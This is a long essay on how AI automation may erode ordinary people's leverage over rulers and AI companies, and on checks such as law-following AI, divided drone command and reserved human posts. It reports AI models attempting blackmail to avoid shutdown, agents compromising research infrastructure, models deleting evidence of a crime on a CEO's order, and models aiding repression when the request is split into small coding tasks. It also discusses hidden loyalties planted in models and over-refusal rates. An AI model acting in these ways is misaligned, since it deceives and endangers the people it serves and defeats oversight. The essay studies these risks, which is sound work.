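so the ruler has to pay them at least 40 to stay loyal. If the ruler weakens the guard until its chance is 30%, a coup is worth −5 and the ruler need not pay extra. But a guard that weak may not hold off a crowd.

R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev pointed out in 2015 that this overlooks the enemies guards inherit when they remove a ruler. If the officers in the example would have only an even chance of holding the palace against a hostile crowd, their overall chance of success falls from 60% to 30%. They then do better to stay loyal, even though nobody has weakened them.

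Automated policing would change that calculation. Once cameras and drones have made the crowd harmless, officers who take the palace can expect to keep it, and the ruler has to pay them 40 again. The last human guards would become more powerful as the public came to matter less to everyone in the palace. The ruler would then have the strongest reason to automate the guards' work too, as with the last group in the bargaining example.

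Guards sometimes free other people. Portuguese army captains overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974, partly because they resented new promotion rules and a long colonial war, and the country held free elections a year later. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that after the Cold War, most successful coups were followed by competitive elections within five years, which had rarely happened before. They credit Western governments that made aid depend on elections. Officers who could live on AI revenue would need that aid less.

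### When AI company staff refuse

Of the groups whose work is still needed, the people who build AI have the most obvious leverage over the few who control it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reversed its decision. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors left.

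The staff won unusually quickly, but they used their leverage to defeat the one body with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. They had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also had a reasonable complaint that the board had barely explained itself. Their victory shows that one person can't run an AI company if its staff oppose them, but that staff may prefer a strong leader to an outside check.

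Google's employees used similar leverage on behalf of people outside the company. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over an Israeli government contract, and in 2025 it dropped the promise. AI agents could not yet replace many engineers, so they don't explain the change. Large layoffs across the technology industry in 2022 and 2023 may have done more to make workers cautious.

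In autumn 2026 some staff left individually. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

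Resigning draws public attention and deprives a company of skilled work, but it also removes from the company the people most likely to object. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom would refuse to help with a secret abuse of power, a team of ten chosen at random would have only an 11% chance of including none of the 200. If 150 of them resigned, the chance of a team without objectors would rise to about 55%. A leader who chose the team carefully could avoid objectors in both cases, but would find it easier after the resignations. Bengio's advice makes most sense if the departures slow the company or lead to outside rules, and least if the company can replace the people who leave.

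Even senior staff may doubt that they can restrain the industry from inside. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The same weekend, OpenAI published figures on how AI was speeding up the company's research.

### AI that does the laboratories' own work

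A staff walkout is a weaker threat if the work can continue without the people who walked out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of coding agents with the hours worked by people in the company's research organisation. The agents' total was smaller before June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one worked by a person.

An agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's. OpenAI reports that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. Of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed someone to step in at least once.

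In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The engineers who write that software are still a bottleneck.

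This pattern is a concern because a person who monitors training is well placed to notice tampering, such as someone giving a model a hidden loyalty. The company may need that person less even though the rest of society needs them more. Agents also reduce contact between researchers. OpenAI says several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. That saves time, but it also means fewer colleagues learn what an experiment is for.

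Anthropic's estimates are consistent with this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of research judgement in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. People may have chosen unusually badly at such points, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary decisions.

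Google DeepMind found less change. Its October 2026 report, which Decrypt covered, said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors. Both statements could be true if research has become harder and AI's help has only kept progress steady. The October report is better evidence of how much the laboratory still needs its staff, because it measures the work people still do.

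In late 2026, AI researchers still have considerable leverage, but probably less than OpenAI's researchers had in 2023. If a laboratory eventually needs only 50 people to set its direction, a walkout by everyone else would only delay the laboratory. Those 50 would probably be the best paid and the closest to the chief executive. The laboratory would also have fewer people who could report wrongdoing, however well the law protected them.

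AI company staff can therefore stop one person from ruling alone for as long as the company needs them. Displaced people gain a voice only if the staff want to give them one, as Google's staff did in 2018. Clerks have no vote in an AI company, and an engineer with valuable shares may profit when software replaces those clerks.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Even a company whose staff all obey has competitors. If several companies sell equally good AI, no single owner can use it to dominate everyone else. Economists ask whether the industry will stay that way or turn into a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that

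C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of splitting production between two firms. Railways are the usual example, because a second track costs as much as the first. Training a leading AI model is very expensive and answering one more question with it is cheap, so Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly.

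Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of building a competing AI model falls very quickly. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that the DeepSeek figure leaves out the company's earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib answer that others can now copy the method without repeating that research. They think open-weight models, which are free to download, usually trail the leading models by about six months.

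They also dispute that the leader's advantage grows with its number of users, as it does for social networks, which become more useful as more people join. When AI companies depended on ever more human-written text, data from users might have given the largest company a lasting lead. But the main way to improve models is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good practice problems than on having many customers.

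How cheap is it to follow? Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. A model that cost $1 billion would then cost about $600 million to match six months later, which few companies could afford. Most of the saving comes from settling for something slightly worse. If doubling a model's performance takes about 1,000 times the computing power, then a model 90% as good needs roughly

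0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35% as much. The cost falls to about $210 million.

The missing 10% hardly matters to someone who wants help contesting a tax bill, but it might matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a drone battle, where the slightly better system could win most of the time. Cheap systems that trail the leader therefore protect people better from high prices than from force.

### Why six months might become a long time

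A company's lead in ability can also grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its follower when its AI becomes good enough to make its research four times as fast. The follower reaches the same stage six months later and speeds up by the same amount. By then the leader has made what used to be two years' progress, so the follower is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is four times as large.

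80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously and says a leader could entrench its advantage if it began far enough ahead. But it lists reasons the effect might be weak. The feedback from AI research to better AI could die out, which would let others catch up. Companies might also come to rely less on expensive training and more on running models for longer on each problem, which would let more firms compete. DeepMind's steady progress in October suggests that a fourfold acceleration had not yet begun there.

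Secrecy could hide a widening lead. Followers learn partly from the answers of public models, and they can't learn this way from a model that a company keeps for internal use. The estimate that competitors trail by six months is also based on released models, so it is weak evidence of how far they trail the best model inside a laboratory.

AI models that anyone can download for free are harder to take away than access to a company's service, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. They give opponents of a government or a company a tool that neither can switch off. But running AI at scale takes chips and electricity, so a ministry that runs a million copies of a model can do much more with it than a tenants' association that runs one.

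### What competition does for displaced people

AI companies could hold a lot of power even in a competitive market. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 in which the world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is today. They say wealth may be more equal in this world than it is now, but they still call the companies "immensely powerful".

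Each company's revenue in that world would be about 1.5% of world output. No company reaches even 1% today, as 80,000 Hours points out. When that much of the economy depends on one firm, the firm can affect millions of people by changing what its models will do, even if its shareholders earn little from it. But four such companies are much safer than one, because a customer or government threatened by one can turn to another.

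This competition might leave displaced people worse off. The director of the electricity company would welcome four suppliers undercutting one another, because the software that replaces the clerks would become cheaper. Goldstein and Salib expect some of the new wealth to reach small businesses and ordinary people, but accept that nothing guarantees it. A displaced clerk who can afford excellent AI may be able to start a business or write a stronger complaint, but would still have lost the power to refuse to process a disconnection.

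Political rivals can give people a voice if the rivals need their support. In 1867 Disraeli's Conservatives, who had no majority in the British parliament, accepted amendments that gave the vote to many more working men than their bill had proposed. They did so partly from fear of unrest and partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Displaced people who already have votes could benefit from such a contest. They would gain much less from rivalry between two companies or two generals competing for chips.

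Foreign rivals may even cause power to concentrate at home. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a single council of officials and company executives. Years later, the president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies. The council's own AI systems warn of economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The United States still has a powerful rival, but Americans have fewer ways to restrain the council.

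### Could the few lose control too?

Some writers expect the AI systems to end human concentration of power by displacing the people at the top. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* assumes that AI replaces people totally and describes the resulting society as a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the bottom would do all the work, the state at the top would enforce the law, and a thin layer of shareholders would sit in between. The shareholders would produce nothing and have no army, so their wealth would depend entirely on the state respecting their property.

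In a war, the state wants the shareholders' factories. Today, seizing companies usually hurts a government later, because people stop investing and working hard when they expect to lose the results. Obedient AI, however, would keep working for the new owner. Borretti concludes that the state would eventually expropriate the shareholders and that nobody could stop it.

Competition between states would then push leaders to give up power to AI systems. Leaders sleep, read slowly and understand far less than their AI advisers, so waiting for their approval could lose a war. Each government would therefore hand over more decisions, until the humans in charge only chose from lists that AI systems had prepared. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic version, in which politicians still vote but ask AI what to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law means. The researchers also think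 companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose to those that don't.

Rulers have lost power to their helpers before. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of the government to officials called mayors of the palace. By the eighth century the mayors commanded the army and the kings had little beyond the title. In 751 the mayor Pepin deposed the last Merovingian king, Childeric, and took the crown. The kings had lost their power by letting the mayors do the work of governing, not by losing a war to them. Peasants had no more say under Pepin than before.

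*How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, currently requires company directors to be human. This rule leaves people with the legal right to reject what an AI system recommends, but it can't ensure that they decide anything themselves, since a board can approve every recommendation. The paper proposes a new kind of company that humans would own but AI systems would run.

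Borretti's argument is most convincing where speed decides the outcome, as in air defence or financial trading. A government loses little by taking a week to decide whom to tax or whether to close a newspaper, so its leaders could keep making those decisions themselves for much longer. The argument about shareholders is also weaker under partial replacement, because a state that seized a company would still need the people who know how to run it, and some of them might leave. Borretti accepts that an economy with productive roles for people might outperform one run entirely by AI, but is not convinced that it would.

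This argument also conflicts with the hope that rivals will keep power spread out. Competition forces leaders to hand decisions to AI. A ruler with no serious competitors could let people keep making decisions, even slowly, and might keep control for life. Rivals could therefore prevent one person from ruling alone but make it more likely that people eventually lose control to AI.

That outcome would not give displaced people a voice, since they would have no more influence over the machines than over the former owners. But the prospect of it could help them indirectly if powerful people saw it coming. 80,000 Hours argues that most powerful people have a lot to lose from extreme concentration, because nearly all of them would end up outside the winning group. An executive who expects to be displaced next has the same reason to support strong protections as an engineer in that position, but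 may also conclude that the safest course is to try to be in the winning group.

### Fear that the AI will turn on its user

Distrust of AI could restrain the few before they lose control of it, both by deterring some coup plotters and by slowing the replacement of people. 80,000 Hours suggests that people would deploy AI less if they doubted that it shared their goals, so fewer people would lose leverage.

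There are reasons to distrust AI systems. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

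But OpenAI kept using its computers. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but more work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power shifts to other uses when new controls take effect. Fear of one system may therefore change which AI an organisation uses without much reducing its total use of AI.

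A would-be ruler could react the same way. An older, weaker model that has behaved well for two years may be good enough to run surveillance or audit opponents, even if nobody dares to use the newest one. Fear also restrains people least when they are desperate. A president who expects to be imprisoned within weeks may accept an AI guard that could later turn on him.

Researchers have excellent reasons to make AI reliable, since an AI that pursues its own goals could harm everyone, but their success would weaken this restraint further. A ruler's fear of trusting machines protects displaced people only by delaying their replacement. During that delay, the ruler still has to listen to the human guards, but they may ask only for more pay.

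## Checks that do not depend on being needed

A ruler's fear of untested machines protects people only until the machines have passed enough tests. Three questions help identify checks that might last longer. Does the check still work when the people it protects can no longer strike or revolt? Who can remove it? Must it be in place before AI replaces those people, or could they still win it afterwards?

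A law could bar the electricity company from cutting off a household until a judge has heard the household's case. This protection doesn't rely on clerks who might refuse to cut people off, so it would remain after AI replaced them. Parliament could repeal the law, but the company's director couldn't. Residents could still get such a law passed after the clerks had gone, provided their votes counted and the company did not yet control parliament.

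### Votes, courts and constitutions

Elections are the obvious check, because a displaced clerk's vote counts as much as an engineer's. 80,000 Hours suggests that elections could continue but matter less, because AI might change society faster than voters can respond, and because misinformation and lobbying could distort the results. If AI made research four times as fast, a four-year term would contain sixteen years of progress at today's rate. Voters might choose a government when a few clerks had lost their jobs and not vote again until most office workers had lost theirs.

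Rulers more often manipulate elections than abolish them. They change who may vote, what the opposition may say or who counts the ballots, and they need officials to do this. Forethought is especially concerned about loyal AI replacing the staff of bodies meant to check the people in power, such as electoral commissions.

Courts also depend on people to carry out their decisions. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. He later withdrew the Guard, but a mob replaced it, and the students could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers. The ruling took effect because the president chose to enforce it and soldiers obeyed him. If machines had done the soldiers' work, enforcement would have depended on the president alone.

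Constitutional limits are hard to remove lawfully. An amendment to the US constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so neither a president nor a narrow majority can repeal a limit. A ruler can still ignore a limit if nobody with any power objects. Votes, courts and constitutions already exist, so displaced people can use them to obtain other protections. But they can't by themselves force a ruler who commands obedient machines to comply.

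### AI that refuses illegal orders

Courts would depend much less on a police commander's goodwill if police robots put the law before the commander's orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require this of AI agents in high-stakes work, especially in government.

An AI agent that is loyal only to its boss has been called an "AI henchman". It resembles the "bad man" in an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when he expects breaking it to do him more harm than good. A human official with this attitude still has prison to fear, but an AI henchman does not, so its only reason to obey the law is to keep its boss out of trouble.

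O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop medicine the prisoner needs to keep his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because American civil-rights law allows such claims only against a "person", the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and many states are largely immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from some government posts unless someone had shown that they rigorously follow the law, much as the United States already bars most people with serious criminal convictions from the FBI and the armed forces.

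AI that follows the law can act as a check even when people have lost the ability to strike, but whoever writes the laws can weaken it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The government had arrested or intimidated many of its opponents in parliament, so a law-following AI might have had grounds to reject the act. But most German judges and officials accepted it, and an AI that had learned the law from them would probably have accepted it too. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup, such as giving an AI system a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal.

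A rule against helping with *illegitimate* seizures of power, like the one in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, would cover some of these cases. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude to a human soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude on it, so the company can remove the rule. An essay in Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a real constitution limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document is not meant to do.

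One remedy is to make the document hard to amend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early for this, because the document is at best a second draft on extremely hard questions. He is probably right, but keeping the document easy to correct also makes it easy for the company to delete good rules.

### Do AI models follow such rules?

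In March 2026, Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as a request for a system to disrupt protests and identify their organisers. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

All five models complied with almost every request when the purpose was visible only in the software Hall asked them to edit. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social-credit database. Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that gave worse answers to people it had identified as the company's critics. A government could exploit this by dividing a repressive project into small programming jobs. The same method works on people, since most Manhattan Project workers didn't know they were building a bomb.

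According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since adopted the test for training and evaluation, and a later model, Opus 4.8, did better on it. A model trained on a test may still fail on requests that look different, so Hall calls for new scenarios that developers can't see in advance. Hall also points out that testing a public model can't reveal what the head of an AI company could do with a private version.

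*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) also tested whether 16 models would obey a plainly criminal order. In its scenario, the model monitors staff messages at a fictional company and has been told to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee discovers fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement and then sends a message saying that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive writes that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and tells the AI to delete the employee's messages.

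The models deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs, though four of the models never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied all ten times, while its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee all ten times, so developers can evidently make large improvements. But this was only one scenario, and some models may have realised it was a test.

Less dramatic pressure can also lead AI agents to break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives and managers' demands each caused substantial noncompliance with regulations, even when the assistant's instructions stated the rule. Naming the penalty could reduce compliance further by leading the models to weigh the penalty against the gain from breaking the rule, as Holmes's bad man does. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested agents on harmless everyday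 requests and also concluded that existing training did not make them obey the law reliably enough.

The broadest test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covers requests to gain power by means that are neither illegal nor harmful. The 24 American and Chinese models tested refused 3.1% of requests that would give the user power without taking it from anyone, 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else, and 41.3% of requests that would cause a whole society to lose power. Refusing isn't always right, since winning an election also takes power from someone. But average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a ruler can choose a model that rarely refuses.

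Caution built into AI models can also protect rulers from their critics. *An Export We Don't Want*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, tested models with requests for politically critical material about ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14% of requests about the others. A displaced clerk may therefore get less help with a protest leaflet in the countries where it is most needed, while the ruler could use a private model without this caution.

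Hall takes seriously the objection that companies shouldn't decide what an elected government may do. The defence department raised the same objection against Anthropic. A request to score "citizen engagement" could be part of ordinary administration or of a system of repression, and the model often can't distinguish the two. Legislatures could partly answer the objection by writing the model's most important refusals into law, so that neither the company nor the president decides them alone.

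### Dividing control of the machines

Using several AI suppliers makes refusal more likely only if the ruler needs all of them. Suppose five AI systems each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an abusive order, like the five groups of workers in the bargaining example. If each system runs an essential part of the operation, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them stops it, the same as with the workers. If any one system can do the whole job, the ruler can try each in turn, and the chance that all five refuse is

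0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. If all five are copies of one model, they will tend to obey or refuse together, and the chance of a refusal is only about 20%. Models from different companies are probably somewhere in between, because developers train them in similar ways.

Forethought recommends that armies develop their AI with several independent suppliers and let no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

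Suppose a coup takes 200 armed drones, and each officer whom a plotter approaches has a 30% chance of reporting the plot. An officer who controls 200 drones doesn't need to approach anybody. If the law limits each officer to 50, the plotter has to recruit three others, and the chance that none of them reports the plot is 0.7³, or 34%. With a limit of 20 drones, the plotter has to recruit nine others, and the chance falls to 4%. Automation had removed the need to recruit others, which is the most dangerous part of a conspiracy for the plotter, and the limit restores that need.

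Dividing command of military drones among ten officers slows the response to a real attack, since the officers have to coordinate. A head of state who appoints all ten can choose friends. Dividing command also doesn't help if someone has built the same hidden loyalty into the AI models that run all the drones. Forethought therefore wants auditors to inspect a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that trained it. Developers should also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places so that others can detect later tampering, although a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody inserted during training.

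### Who should get access?

Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to use it in secret, but it also raises the risk of theft and misuse. Suppose that each year, every organisation with access to a dangerous system has a 30% chance of noticing an abuse of power and a 1% chance of leaking the system. With five organisations, there is an 83% chance that somebody notices and about a 5% chance of a leak, so the first few provide most of the protection. With fifty, somebody is almost certain to notice, but the chance of a leak rises to about 39%.

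Forethought recommends widely sharing AI that is good at political and business strategy, but giving hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems. Military abilities would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee them. Legislators from all the major parties should be told what the systems can do and who is using them. Opposition politicians have a strong reason to look for abuses that the president's supporters might overlook.

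Some people favour a single national AI project, partly because of the risk of misuse. Such a project might also reduce dangerous races between companies, spend more on safety and protect its models better from foreign spies. Forethought accepts these advantages but would avoid centralisation unless other risks made it necessary. Outsiders could not audit a project whose staff understood hidden loyalties far better than they did, and no rival's AI would be good enough to monitor its systems. A government that created such a project could put it under legislative committees, courts and perhaps allied countries. This would be much easier when founding the project than after its leaders had gained exclusive access to the best AI.

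### Posts to keep for people

A government could avoid AI henchmen by refusing to employ AI. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on such a ban but give several reasons for scepticism. Citizens would miss out on better public services, the government might need AI to supervise private AI systems that people can no longer evaluate unaided, and foreign rivals might use AI anyway. A narrower option is to keep people in the posts where their refusal matters most.

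The best posts to keep for people are those whose holders can stop a serious abuse before it happens and whose work doesn't need to be fast. They include judges, election officials, prosecutors who decide whom to charge and tax officials who decide whom to audit. People could also approve the use of force against civilians. In AI companies, Forethought proposes that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work, so that anyone building a hidden loyalty into an AI system would have to get it past several teams.

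The cost depends mostly on how many decisions people have to make. Suppose the electricity company must keep 20 of its 400 clerks to approve disconnections. They cost 800,000 a year, a twentieth of the old wage bill. If the company wants to disconnect 200 households a day, the clerks have 48 minutes for each case, but if software proposes 10,000 a day, they have less than a minute and will approve almost anything. A law that reserves a post for people therefore also has to limit their workload, and that limit slows the director down.

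Such delays would be dangerous in air defence, but in courts and tax offices they would hardly weaken a country against its rivals. Police work is more like the courts, since a government rarely needs to arrest thousands of people within minutes. A ruler who claims to need that speed may be the kind of ruler the check is meant to restrain.

People who keep a post because the law requires it are easier to intimidate than engineers whose work nobody else can do. Juries suggest a partial solution. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly, and the court fined the jurors for it. One of them, Edward Bushel, would not pay and was imprisoned until the chief justice of another court ruled that judges can't punish jurors for their verdict. Bushel's power came from the legal requirement for a jury's verdict, not from any need for his skills, and the ruling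 protected later jurors.

Random selection would make it harder for a ruler to fill such posts with supporters, and a short term would leave less time to bribe whoever holds them. Neither would suit work that takes years to learn. Legislatures should reserve these posts early, because once AI has done a job for ten years, few people may still know how to do it.

### Taxes on AI

Governments that tax mainly wages will need another source of revenue if AI takes over much of the work. *Position* cites a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can collect by taxing labour:

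(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1 and owners of capital receive 40% of income, the government can collect at most 37.5% of output. If they receive 90%, it can collect at most about 9%.

The paper's solution is a token tax. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that sold $1 million of tokens would owe $100,000. The cloud company whose computers run the model would check the number of tokens, so that the AI company couldn't easily understate its sales. The country where customers use the AI would receive the money, even if the model runs elsewhere. Organisations that run a model on their own computers would be harder to tax, and the paper leaves this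 as an open problem.

The token tax would do little to slow the replacement of the electricity company's clerks. To avoid discouraging investment, the paper proposes taxing only AI that consumers use and exempting sales between businesses, so the company's accounts software would not be taxed. The tax might fund support for the clerks, but it would not remove the director's incentive to replace them.

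A tax on consumers' purchases could also move the government closer to being a rentier state. The government would still have some interest in consumers having money to spend, but that interest would be weak if most of the money came from the government.

### Does money give people a voice?

Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a public fund built on its oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Alaskans could still vote against the politicians responsible, but people who depended on a similar payment in a country without free elections could not.

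A secure income helps people take part in politics by giving them time to organise and money to pay a lawyer or support a newspaper. But if an official can stop one person's payments, the official has power over that person, as Southern planters had over the sharecroppers they helped. An equal payment to everybody is safer because a ruler can't cut off a critic without changing the rules for all.

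In The New Republic, Paolo Natali argues that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaced them, and dismisses retraining and compensation as temporary relief. Unlike a government payment, shares give their owners legal rights against the company. Whether they also give owners any control depends on the voting rules. If displaced workers and other investors own 80% of an AI company with one vote per share, and its founder owns 20% with ten votes per share, the founder has 71% of the votes.

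People in need may also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply while inflation was very high, and a small number of investors and managers gained control of much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but a fund manager would then usually cast the workers' votes. The government or company that appointed the manager could gain the influence that the shares were meant to give workers.

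Drago and Laine distrust any arrangement in which people are comfortable but powerless, because greed and competition between states don't stop once everyone is rich. They would rather develop technology that keeps people economically useful. They cite research on ancient weapons as a precedent. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield, but iron was common enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

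Drago and Laine's approach would preserve people's leverage instead of compensating them for its loss. Governments can fund tools that make workers more productive, but they can't make companies prefer those tools. If software that replaces clerks is cheaper than software that helps them, the director will buy the replacement. The approach could still delay the loss of leverage, which would give people more time to secure other checks.

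### Disclosure and the regulators behind it

Disclosure works only if someone who learns about an abuse can act on it. A newspaper story about secret police robots does little if the courts, legislature and army all obey the person who ordered the robots. But many abuses of power depend on secrecy, and a plotter who expects exposure may never start.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and bars them from retaliating against certain whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

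These laws mainly address accidents and catastrophic misuse. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An executive who gave a model a hidden loyalty might not cause such an incident for years, and a president who used AI to audit opponents might never cause one. SB 53's whistleblower protections also mainly cover employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, and fewer of them will remain as AI takes over this work.

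Forethought proposes requiring more disclosure about who holds power, including who uses the most capable AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. The requirement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could replace some of the whistleblowers a company no longer employs, although an executive able to retrain the model could switch them off.

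An outsider who discovers an abuse also has to find out who is responsible. In the AI-run companies that *How to Count AIs* proposes, a digital certificate would link each official action to the human owners, so a court would know whom to summon. This would help displaced people sue an owner, but not if courts no longer dared to rule against owners.

The main bills in Congress would create a new danger, because the regulator could become powerful. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where they might notice a model's hidden loyalty. None had become law by early December.

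The president appoints the commerce secretary and can dismiss them. A president who wanted an AI company to remove its limits on surveillance could threaten to withhold approval for its next model, and the defence department's treatment of Anthropic suggests this is plausible. Leaving the companies unsupervised would be dangerous too, since their executives are among the people most able to abuse the technology. Congress could reduce the danger by making evaluators report to both parties and by requiring a court to agree before the government blocks a model.

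A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress included a version of that last safeguard. According to The Next Web, the government would have had to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main alternative, and they had a point if the goal is to stop dangerous models quickly. But a court hearing makes it harder for a president to use safety as a pretext, and judges could hear urgent cases within days while still requiring evidence.

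### Bargaining before the leverage goes

Under the revolt model, workers whom AI may replace have a reason to bargain while they still have leverage, because they could not enforce a promise after losing it. The dockers and Hollywood writers did this. Forethought likewise wants its safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

People who bargain early should care more about how long a guarantee lasts than how generous it is. Suppose one law pays displaced workers 30 units a year but has a 20% chance of repeal each year, while another pays 15 and has a 2% chance. Over twenty years, the first law pays about 119 on average and the second about 244. A constitutional right, a reserved post or control over part of the military's AI may therefore be worth more than a large payment that legislators can cancel in next year's budget.

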